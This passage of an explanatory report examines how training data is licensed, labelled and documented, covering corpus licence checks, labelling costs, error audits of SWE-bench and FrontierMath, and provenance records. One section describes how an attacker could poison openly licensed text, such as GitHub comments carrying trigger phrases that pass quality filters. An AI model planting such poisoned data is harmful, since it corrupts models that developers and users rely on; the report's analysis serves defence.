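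Kandpal and colleagues had to check web pages by hand. They searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages that mention CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright. Many of these pages were false matches. A news article might credit a CC BY photograph while its own text remained under ordinary copyright, and Baack and colleagues say that no automatic method can tell which part of a page a licence covers. Kandpal's team therefore inspected the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most text, and kept only the 537 where they could confirm that the licence covered all the text.

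Automatic searches also miss pages that are openly licensed. Many sites show their licence as an image badge, which a text search doesn't find. Other sites use wording such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", or put "All rights reserved" next to a CC BY licence. The team found no reliable automatic way to handle these problems and often relied on human review.

YouTube lets people mark their uploads as CC BY, even when they upload other people's films. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering "rampant", so they chose channels by hand instead of searching for the CC BY mark. They picked over 2,000 channels that regularly publish original speech under an open licence. These supplied 1.1 million videos with more than 470,000 hours of content, which the team transcribed by machine.

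Checks of this kind cost much less than reading the text. If each domain or channel takes 15 minutes to review, 1,000 domains and 2,000 channels would take 750 hours. That would cost $15,000 at $20 an hour, the wage used earlier for spot checks, or $300,000 if a lawyer did all of it at $400 an hour. Reading a billion documents would cost $333 million. The checks cost less because one decision about permission can cover a whole site or channel, whereas an error or a planted sentence can be in any document.

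The New York Public Library has estimated that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright. According to Baack and colleagues, nobody has yet identified which books these are. Matching renewals to original registrations is hard because the forms differ and the Copyright Office has changed its numbering system several times. Other books are certainly in the public domain, but the only scans belong to organisations that restrict access. The Common Pile mostly avoids the problem of checking renewals by using American books from before 1929.

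The team acknowledges that some laundered text has probably got through and that owners may have changed their licences since it collected the text in late 2024. It also notes that a public-domain government report may quote a book still in copyright, and that an author who chose CC BY in 2010 gave a very broad permission but may never have thought about language models. The team also had to rely on other people's licence data for code and research papers. The makers of a large code collection had detected the code licences automatically, and the licence data for papers came from Semantic Scholar, a scholarly search engine.

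### Where other collections drew the line

Builders of other open collections have made different choices about which licences to accept and how much checking to do. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, assembled 154.56 billion tokens of German text from 41 sources. They say they trusted the licences they were given without auditing them. To limit the risk, they used established providers such as national libraries, universities and government agencies. They argue that open German text is too scarce for stricter rules.

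*Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller Danish collection with a stricter rule. Each licence must be "traceable", meaning that the record must include the reason for the claim. Noting that *Alice in Wonderland* is in the public domain isn't enough, but adding that its author died in 1898 lets anyone check the claim.

| Collection | Size | Accepts CC BY-SA? | How its builders handle licences |
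|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB, mostly English | Yes | Select sources whose licences seem to come from the rights holder, with hand checks of web domains and video channels |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens, many languages | Yes | Do not keep full licence records for every document, and use OpenAlex |
| KL3M | 1.35 trillion tokens, English | No | Rely mainly on government documents |
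| German Commons | 155 billion tokens, German | Yes | Trust established institutions without a separate audit |
| Danish Dynaword | 4.8 billion tokens, Danish | Yes | Record the reason for each licence claim, and sometimes ask for legal advice |

KL3M excludes text under share-alike licences such as CC BY-SA, since nobody is sure what such a licence requires of a model trained on the text. This is the most cautious rule about permission, but it removes Wikipedia and leaves mostly government prose.

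The builders also disagree about particular sources. Gienapp and colleagues include YouTube Commons and OpenAlex, both of which Kandpal and colleagues rejected. The two sources make up almost a tenth of the German Commons. But Gienapp and colleagues applied stricter licence and quality rules than Common Corpus did, and only 70 billion of its 112 billion German tokens passed. Enevoldsen and colleagues rejected the Danish part of Common Corpus because the scanning software had made most of the text unreadable, though it may have been legal to use.

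Clear rights are easiest to establish for old or official text, so the collections are skewed toward it. News makes up 47% of the German Commons, and most of that news comes from historical newspaper archives. Enevoldsen and colleagues' dataset has a disproportionate number of legal documents and little social media. Patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, which has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

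### How well do models trained on open text perform?

Kandpal and colleagues compared datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on their filtered text beat those trained on Common Corpus, KL3M and another open collection on every benchmark. It also beat a model trained on the Pile, the older unlicensed collection used in the medical-poisoning study, on all but two. FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most benchmarks. Their text did best on MMLU and ARC, which test academic and scientific knowledge. It did clearly worse on tests of common sense such as HellaSwag, where a model must pick the likely continuation of an ordinary scene. Blogs and hobby pages help with these tests.

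The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat earlier models of similar size and training compute on more than half of the benchmarks, with a wide lead in coding. The second was trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The team didn't have enough suitable text for the second run, so it repeated some sources up to 16 times.

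These are good results for open text, but the rival models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model that Alibaba released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better than both Comma models on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair, since Qwen3's training run was 18 to 36 times as long. But a developer limited to open text would struggle to match it, because she would run out of text long before 36 trillion tokens.

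The later Danish results are encouraging for a smaller language. Enevoldsen and colleagues trained versions of Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on their collection and on the older Danish Gigaword. When they trained from scratch, their collection improved perplexity by 26% on average compared with Gigaword. Some of this came from having more text, but the improvement was still 18% with equal amounts. When they started from Google's trained model, the improvement from the full collection was only 5.9%. Their collection is also still much smaller than the Danish part of FineWeb, which has about 26 billion tokens.

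### An open licence does not stop poisoning

An attacker can poison openly licensed text without licence laundering. She owns the copyright in whatever she writes, so she can publish poisoned documents under CC BY, and a reviewer who checks the licence will correctly approve them. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, she doesn't have to choose a licence, because the site's terms place comments on a project under the project's own licence. Anyone with an account can generally comment on a public project. The Common Pile includes comment threads from openly licensed projects, drawn from an initial pool of 177 million threads. It keeps each comment as first posted, so malicious text stays in the dataset even if the project's owner later edits it out.

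The 250 documents that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish would be a tiny addition to such a collection. Kandpal and colleagues filter out bad scans, toxic language and near-duplicates, and they remove email addresses and phone numbers. Their quality filters might well catch a page of random tokens, but a polite, fluent and original comment containing a trigger phrase would probably pass every filter.

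Outside contributions to a dataset can also be hard to check. Enevoldsen and colleagues invite anyone to improve their Danish text, and they found that reviewers had no good way to inspect large changes. Even deleting a few bad examples produces a change that is hard to check. They warn that this makes poisoning more likely, and hope that better review tools will help. Old text is safer in one respect, because a novelist writing in 1890 could not have planted a trigger for a language model, although someone could still alter the scanned file.

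## What does checking labels and answers cost, and how many errors remain?

Someone has to look at an item to check its label, because neither a licence nor a complete record of origin shows whether the label is right. Even honest, careful people make mistakes when they do this. A simple label costs a few cents, while an expert's review of one programming task or maths problem can cost more than a hundred times as much. Audits in 2026 found serious flaws in at least 16% of one well-known reference set, about 30% of another and 42% of a third, even though experts had checked all three before publication.

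### The price of a simple label

The labour cost of a set of labels is

items × labels per item × time per label × hourly wage

and the developer then adds one percentage for gold questions and another for management.

Suppose someone wants to know whether each of 100,000 photographs shows a dog or a fox. Three workers label each photograph, taking 30 seconds per label and earning $15 an hour. The 300,000 labels take 2,500 hours and cost $37,500. Gold questions, whose answers are already known, add 10% to the work, bringing the total to $41,250. Recruiting workers, writing instructions and running the software add 30% to that total. The final cost is $53,625, or about 54 cents a photograph.

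Gold questions only work if they look like all the others. The developer compares each worker's answers with the known ones and drops workers who fall below a pass mark, such as 16 out of 20. Someone who guesses between "dog" and "fox" has a 0.6% chance of reaching that mark, while a worker who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. But a worker who is right only 80% of the time still has a 63% chance. Twenty gold questions are therefore enough to catch people who aren't looking at the pictures, but too few to separate good workers from mediocre ones. The scores also depend on the known answers being correct. If whoever wrote them mistakes a coyote for a fox, workers who label it correctly lose marks.

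### Majority voting and shared mistakes

In majority voting, each item gets the label that most workers chose. Suppose there are two possible labels and each worker errs on 10% of items, independently of the others. Three votes then give a wrong label only if at least two workers are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Five votes reduce this to 0.9% but cost two-thirds more. The table continues the example of 100,000 photographs.

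| Labels per photograph | Total cost | Expected wrong labels | Added cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,875 | 10,000 | – |
| 3 | $53,625 | 2,800 | $5 |
| 5 | $89,375 | 856 | $18 |
| 7 | $125,125 | 273 | $61 |

The developer can get the three-vote result for less by buying a third vote only when the first two workers disagree, which happens on 18% of photographs. When they agree, a third vote can't change the outcome. This averages 2.18 labels per photograph and costs about $39,000.

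The error rates in the table depend on the assumption that workers err independently. Suppose 5% of the photographs show Shiba Inus, a dog breed that looks rather like a fox, and 80% of workers call them foxes. One worker gets 80% of these photographs wrong, a majority of three gets 90% wrong, and a majority of five gets 94% wrong. Extra votes make these labels worse because the majority becomes more likely to make the common mistake. If each worker independently mislabels 10% of the other photographs, the overall error rate is 7.1% with three votes and 5.5% with five, and no number of votes will bring it much below 5%.

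High agreement between workers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Adding one picture of a Shiba Inu to the instructions would probably remove more errors than spending another $36,000 on votes, but the developer must first know about the problem. The developer can find it with gold questions only if some of them show Shiba Inus and have the correct answer.

### Estimating each worker's reliability

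Majority voting counts every worker equally. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an alternative in 1979, which estimates how reliable each worker is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. The Dawid-Skene method doesn't need gold questions, because it estimates the workers' reliability and the true labels together:

1. Give every photograph a provisional label by majority vote.
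2. Compare each worker's answers with the provisional labels. Work out how often she says "fox" when the label is fox and how often she says "fox" when it is dog. Also work out how common each label is.
3. For each photograph, calculate the probability that it shows a fox. Multiply the share of foxes in the whole set by the probability that each worker would give the answer she gave if the animal were a fox. Do the same for dog, then divide the fox result by the sum of the two.
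4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose dogs and foxes are equally common, Ana is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. The developer doesn't know this. In the first round, Ana agrees with the majority on 83% of photographs and Ben and Carl each agree with it on 76%, so she looks only slightly better. With enough photographs, further rounds bring the estimates close to the true figures.

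Suppose Ana labels a photograph "fox" and the other two label it "dog". The calculation gives 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076 for fox and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009 for dog. The probability of a fox is 0.076 ÷ 0.085, or about 89%, so the Dawid-Skene method chooses Ana's label over the majority's. With these three workers, majority voting would get about 18% of the photographs wrong and the Dawid-Skene method about 5%, for the same labelling cost.

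The method also makes use of errors that favor one label. If a worker answers "dog" whenever she is unsure, her "fox" answers are much stronger evidence than her "dog" answers.

The estimates require each worker to label a fair number of items that others have also labelled. The method also assumes that workers' errors are independent given an item's true label, so it also fails when several workers mistake Shiba Inus for foxes. Those workers agree with one another and look reliable, while the one dog breeder who disagrees gets a low rating. The same problem arises when workers copy each other's answers. A developer who has gold questions can fix their labels at the known answers, so that the estimates don't depend only on agreement between workers.

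### What experts cost

By the same formula, expert checking costs much more, because both the wage and the time per item are higher. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, with three developers reviewing each task. If each of these 5,097 reviews took half an hour at $50 an hour, the top of the range that Kandpal and Raffel cite for data labelling, the labour would have cost about $127,000. OpenAI kept 500 tasks, so the labour would have cost about $255 per task kept.

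Writing new questions costs more than checking old ones. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to a forum post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, Epoch paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 to contribute. If that was the price per problem, the original 350 problems cost between $105,000 and $350,000 before review.

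The total can be far higher. The host of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* talks of spending millions of dollars to build benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, cites GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023. Many experts reviewed each question and also tried questions from other fields, to confirm, for example, that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. He thinks this was worth the money because GPQA remained useful for about two years, while models quickly mastered some cheaper tests.

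### Errors in older test sets

Researchers had found many errors in popular test sets before these expensive benchmarks existed. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) examined ten of them using confident learning, a method that compares each label with a trained model's predictions and flags items where the two conflict. People then checked the flagged items. The team estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, a minimum because people checked only the flagged items. Correcting or removing the errors didn't change the ranking of the models.

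An error rate of 3.3% in the answer key did little harm when the best models failed a third of the questions. But if a model answers 97% of the sound questions correctly and the key wrongly marks it down on the remaining 3.3% of the set, it will appear to fail about 6% of the questions, and more than half of those failures will be errors in the key. As models improve, bad items make up a growing share of their apparent failures, so auditors who look at those failures will find a high error rate even if the set as a whole is fairly good.

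### SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report on GitHub. The model receives the report and the program's code, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which the project's programmers wrote when they fixed the bug.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the original tasks were unfair. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to screen reviewers, much like gold questions. Reviewers then rated how vague each bug report was and how often its tests would reject a valid fix. OpenAI discarded a task if even one of its three reviewers found a severe problem, rather than taking a majority vote, and this removed 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one.

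This rule catches more flawed tasks than a majority vote but also discards more sound ones. Suppose each reviewer independently notices a flaw 70% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks. A majority vote would miss 22% of the flawed tasks. OpenAI's rule would miss under 3%, but it would also discard 27% of the sound ones. If reviewers performed this well and discarded 68.3% of the tasks, about 5% of the remaining tasks would be flawed. Epoch AI, which cited the three-person review as its main reason for confidence, estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed.

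*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered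 all three, but the task described only one. The other seven tasks had various other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, not to the whole set. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks would be flawed, or 16.4%, which is still well above Epoch's estimate. The gap would arise if reviewers each noticed only about 57% of the flaws, or if they noticed more but tended to miss the same ones. A model that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would then score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement.

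The other 362 tasks may also include flawed ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, evidently because its training data included them. A model can therefore pass an unfair test from memory, so o3's consistent success on a task is weak evidence that the task is sound. An audit of failures also misses tests that are too easy to pass.

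### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the data-labelling company Scale AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The team had tried to prevent the flaws that OpenAI later found in the older set. People rewrote each task description, added missing information and listed the requirements that the tests would check. Where a solution needed a function or class with a particular name, the description gave that name. The team ran each test several times to make sure it reliably accepted the original programmers' solution. Human reviewers then discarded tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

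OpenAI audited the public tasks in July 2026, after the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and reached a judgment before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken.

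These figures are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public set, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Some tests were again too strict, and some descriptions omitted requirements that the tests checked. The auditors also found descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed a missing requirement, remembered the original solution or passed a test that was too lenient. The flaws therefore push scores both up and down, and adding back the missing 30% would not correct a score.

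OpenAI has an interest in these results, because tests that reject correct answers understate its models' abilities. But its reviewers also reported lenient tests, which overstate them, and the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified are easy to check. The percentages are less certain, since engineers and agents disagreed about dozens of tasks.

### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, which also makes it expensive to check. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reports that the organisation had estimated an error rate of 7% at release. By October, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious figure. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it found faults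 in two of the hardest problems, one in the program that graded the answers and the other in the wording. It also found a misworded public problem that several models had answered correctly as written but been marked wrong on.

Epoch then had AI systems review the whole set. By May, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, they had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch promised corrected scores after a full human review. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. So 147 of the original 350 problems had contained errors, or 42%, which is six times the original estimate.

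Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. For example, if a mathematician has the right idea but drops a minus sign in the final answer, a model that gets the sign right is marked wrong. Every model scored higher on the corrected set, though the ranking stayed similar.

The errors had also misled Epoch AI about how hard the problems were. In October 2025, Epoch counted 165 of 290 private problems that at least one model had solved. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. But 42% of the set had errors, so many of the unsolved problems were probably wrong. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of these problems. Better models and a better answer key both contributed to the improvement, but comparing the old and new scores doesn't show how much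 each contributed.

### Checking with language models

Language models make some of this checking much cheaper. If a model reads 1,000 tokens for each of the 100,000 photographs in the earlier example, at $5 per million tokens, labeling the whole set costs $500. The developer could then buy one human label per photograph, and a second only where the person and the model disagree. If people and the model each err independently on 10% of the photographs, this gives the same 2.8% error rate as three human votes, but costs about $21,600 instead of $53,600.

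For expert work, a model can choose which items people examine. Having five engineers review each of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks would have required 3,655 reviews, and OpenAI's filter reduced this to 1,430. OpenAI says that models can now find flaws that were previously too costly to look for, and Epoch's experience supports this. Mathematicians who vetted FrontierMath missed most of its errors, and the large correction came only after an AI-assisted review.

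The savings in the photograph example depend on the person and the model making errors independently, but a model may make the same mistakes as the people it checks. Suppose they make the same mistake on 5% of the photographs, instead of the 1% expected by chance. Those photographs never reach a second person, and the final error rate is 6% instead of 2.8%. The person and the model also disagree less often, so the developer pays slightly less and sees fewer signs of labeling errors.

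Having several models vote on a label may not help much, because models tend to resemble one another. Epoch AI divided its FrontierMath results into six groups of runs, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems that any model had solved, 140 were solved by at least two groups. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. These figures cover problems solved rather than labeling errors, but they suggest that five models provide much less than five independent opinions.

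Shared errors do more damage when a model's labels become training data. Developers train most language models on similar web text, so the labelling model and the new model may start with the same misconception. A person with different knowledge might have corrected it, but a new model trained on the labelling model's answers learns it as correct. If the labelling model also wrote the test answers, repeating the misconception raises the new model's score.

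Models are also poor at noticing that a question has no answer. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports on SOOHAK, a set of new maths problems that includes 99 with contradictions or missing assumptions. The best model identified the flaw in just under half of these, and models in the Qwen3 family did so in less than 3%. Giving models more computing power helped them solve the sound problems but didn't help them recognise the flawed ones. The test may somewhat understate how well models can check questions, because a model trying to solve a problem may overlook a flaw that it would find if asked to look for one. Newer models have also overtaken those tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who wants a model to check answers should explicitly ask it to look for faults, and test it on questions with known faults.

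A filter that relies on failed attempts will find tests that are too strict more easily than tests that are too lenient, because a good solution that fails gives the auditor something to investigate, while a bad solution that passes draws no attention. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the public set, and the agent review did so in only 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither shows how many of the other 445 have lenient tests. Having five engineers review a random sample of 100 of those tasks would have given a reasonable estimate. At half an hour per review and $50 an hour, the 500 extra reviews would have cost $12,500. If 5% of the sample were flawed, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

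## Why do records of origin get lost, and what can new ones prove?

Checking an answer doesn't show who wrote it or on what terms. A developer usually looks for those facts on the page where she downloads the dataset, and such pages are often incomplete or wrong. In 2023 a team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers measured how often. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data. The annotators followed five steps for each dataset:

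1. Collect every licence reported for it on GitHub, on Hugging Face (the leading dataset hub), on Papers with Code (a site that linked research papers to their data), in the dataset's paper and in the collection.
2. Look for a licence that the dataset's own authors gave to the data. A licence for the accompanying code didn't count, and neither did a Hugging Face label that someone else had uploaded.
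3. Record whether the licence was a standard one, a custom one, a form for requesting permission, or missing.
4. Note whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or was share-alike, meaning that adapted versions must carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest one counted.
5. Record other facts that a company's lawyers might weigh, such as who created the dataset and where its text first came from. Volunteers went through about 500 papers to find the original sources.

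If this took an hour per dataset at $50 an hour, the whole audit would have cost about $93,000.

The three sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced that share to about 31%, so most of the missing licences existed but the sites had not recorded them. The table shows what happened to a developer who relied on a site's label saying a dataset was free for commercial use.

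| Site | Datasets labelled as commercial | Annotators agreed | Annotators found no licence for the data | Licence forbade commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 349 (67%) | 112 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 (38%) | 164 | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 (89%) | 31 | 7 |

Mahari and colleagues report that the sites were too permissive for 29%, 27% and 16% of all the datasets. These figures look worse than those in the table because they include datasets with a non-commercial licence for which the site listed no licence. Such datasets make up more than two-thirds of GitHub's 29%. A blank is less misleading than a false label, since a careful developer will investigate it or leave the dataset out. The false labels arose mainly because contributors mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

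The audit's annotators relied on what dataset authors claimed, and those authors may not have owned everything in their datasets. The annotators also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although lawyers dispute whether those terms bind people who never agreed to them. These terms made up 12% of the licences recorded, so the number of datasets the audit counted as restricted depends partly on that choice.

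### What later audits found

Two audits from Queen's University in Canada followed licences from datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications that use the models. The first, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,015 datasets labelled with the common permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. These licences let people do almost anything with a work, as long as they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets included the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub.

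A missing licence file is a smaller problem than a false licence, because someone who tags a dataset "MIT" probably wants people to use it. But without the file, a developer who uses the dataset has no document that names the owner and grants permission, and no notice to pass on.

The second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined whether licence conditions carry over from datasets to models and applications. It traced 232,270 chains, each linking one dataset, one model and one application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Because this figure counts chains, popular datasets are counted many times. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs, has no declared licence in the audit and reaches 1,709 applications. The top tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite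 licence had trained on data with none. Settling the rights to a few old datasets would therefore solve much of the problem.

Restrictions rarely reached the end of a chain. Of 15,678 chains that began with a share-alike dataset, only 739 (4.7%) ended with an application under a share-alike licence. Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases, but this doesn't show that anyone took care to pass them on. Permissive licences are the usual choice for software, so a programmer who never looked at the training data would probably have picked one anyway.

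Some of the lost conditions may never have applied. Share-alike licences cover adaptations of a work, and Mahari and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data. The audit therefore shows that the record disappears, but not how often someone broke the law. It also covers only models whose makers declare their training data, which make up 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

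Dataset authors seem to have become more careful about licences. Between 50% and 80% of the datasets that Mahari's team traced from before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12% of those from 2023. But the Queen's team cites a finding that 74.7% of all datasets on Hugging Face still have no recognisable licence tag. The figures from Mahari's team come from a hand search of popular datasets, while the Hugging Face figure covers every dataset uploaded there.

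### How the record gets lost

Many datasets are built from other datasets. The Flan Collection, a popular set of fine-tuning data, combines 450 of them. Each time someone repackages a dataset, they can miscopy its record of origin or leave it out. If each person keeps the record intact 90% of the time, only 59% of records survive five rounds of repackaging. The makers of one widely used language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, declare 21 training datasets. Nine of these have no declared licence and three have share-alike licences. The model is labelled Apache 2.0, and developers of the 1,656 applications that use it see only that label.

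Processing also strips metadata. A row in a raw dataset might hold a recipe, its web address, its author, its date and its licence. The training program needs only the recipe, so a script copies that column and discards the rest. When another script removes duplicates, it may keep the copy from a scraper's site and delete the one from the cook who wrote the recipe. Copyright notices also disappear when people build on a dataset. In the Queen's team's first audit, models kept the notice in only 27.6% of cases where the dataset had a proper one.

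Some licences can't be reconciled. Suppose one source requires adaptations to use CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use, and another requires CC BY-NC-SA, which forbids it. Someone who blends text from both can't obey both licences. Mahari and colleagues found that people who assemble collections frequently overwrite share-alike terms with stricter or looser ones. Even an accurate record may be too complicated to fit in the space provided. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) lists the licence of any collection with more than three different licences as "Various", to indicate that readers should look at the raw data.

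Sources disappear or become impossible to identify. When the Queen's team collected the names that model makers had given for their training datasets, it could match only 10,193 of 12,514 to a dataset on Hugging Face. Many names were incomplete. A model maker might write "reviews", for example, without saying whose. Datasets also get withdrawn. LAION-5B, the list of image addresses described earlier, was removed from Hugging Face after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. The removal was justified, but anyone who had trained on the dataset without keeping a list of the items could no longer use the hub to work out which ones they had used.

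The law can also contribute to the loss of evidence. The EU's exception for text mining requires a company to delete its copies on time, and a company that does so will have no evidence of what it trained on unless it also kept a record. Stober and Dornis note that research organisations may keep their copies to verify their results.

Most web text has no machine-readable author. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but someone who posts a poem on a forum can't edit the forum's file to state their own preferences. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that the file also allows only a yes or a no, so it can't express a condition such as "only non-commercial models may train on this". Stober and Dornis say that the EU's machine-readable opt-out has no technical standard.

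Synthetic data, meaning text or images that a model generated, come from several sources. Suppose a developer takes paragraphs from Wikipedia, asks a commercial chatbot to write questions about them, and publishes the result. Volunteers wrote the paragraphs, which are licensed under CC BY-SA. The questions come from a model whose maker may forbid customers to use its output to build a competitor, and that model was trained on text its maker hasn't listed. No record can show which of all these writers influenced a particular question. In the 2023 audit, about 12% of the datasets contained annotations from OpenAI's models. Some people ignored the terms altogether. Mahari's team gives the example of WizardCoder, a coding model released for commercial use after training on OpenAI output.

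Finally, records get lost because people have little reason to keep good ones. The person who compiles a dataset does the work of documenting it, but strangers get most of the benefit. Disclosure may even harm that person. Longpre and colleagues argue that companies that reveal their training data are easier to sue. A company that keeps poor records also has less to hand over in a lawsuit.

### Datasheets, metadata and bills of materials

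The simplest remedy is written documentation. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what people should use it for. The Data Nutrition Label, a similar scheme modelled on food labels, has a form with 55 questions. At two minutes per question and $50 an hour, it would cost about $90 to fill in. That is cheap for someone who made the dataset, but someone who compiled a collection from 450 downloaded datasets often won't know the answers.

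A datasheet can be wrong, and a reader can't tell whether it is from the document alone. Datasheets are also hard to combine because people write them as prose, so a developer who trains on 450 datasets would have to read 450 separate documents.

Machine-readable metadata solve the second problem. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, puts facts such as a dataset's files, fields, creator and licence in fixed places where software can find them. Nineteen companies, including IBM, Walmart and Pfizer, helped design another format through the Data & Trust Alliance. Mahari's team built a tool that turns its audit into "data provenance cards". A developer picks her datasets, and the tool produces a combined list of their sources, creators and licences. She can also have it leave out anything with a non-commercial licence, a job that would take days by hand.

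A program can read a provenance record, but it can't detect a false statement in it. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books copied from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence. That label was standard and machine-readable, so a program that selected permissively licensed data would have included the books.

A bill of materials lists all the parts of a product, including the parts of its parts. Software companies use these lists to find which products contain a faulty component. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats, now have versions for AI that can list datasets and models. If a hub withdraws a dataset, a company with good bills of materials can search them to find every model that used it, instead of relying on employees' memory.

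A bill of materials is only useful if it is complete, and readers cannot tell an omitted ingredient from one that was never used. The Queen's team also found no tool that could follow a licence from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub, because the people at each stage record their ingredients differently or not at all. Better record-keeping seems possible, since programmers on three large registries of ordinary software have long put the licence in a standard file that automatic tools read. Earlier researchers found incomplete licence information in 7% to 15% of the packages on those registries.

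### What a signature adds

All these records can be altered, but a digital signature makes alterations detectable. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file.

Suppose a firm sells a hospital 50,000 answers to medical questions, with a signed statement that a licensed doctor has reviewed every answer. If a hacker changes a dose while the file is in transit, the signature no longer matches and the hospital rejects the file. But if no doctor ever looked at the answers and one of the doses was wrong from the start, the signature still matches. It shows that the firm vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the firm's statement is true.

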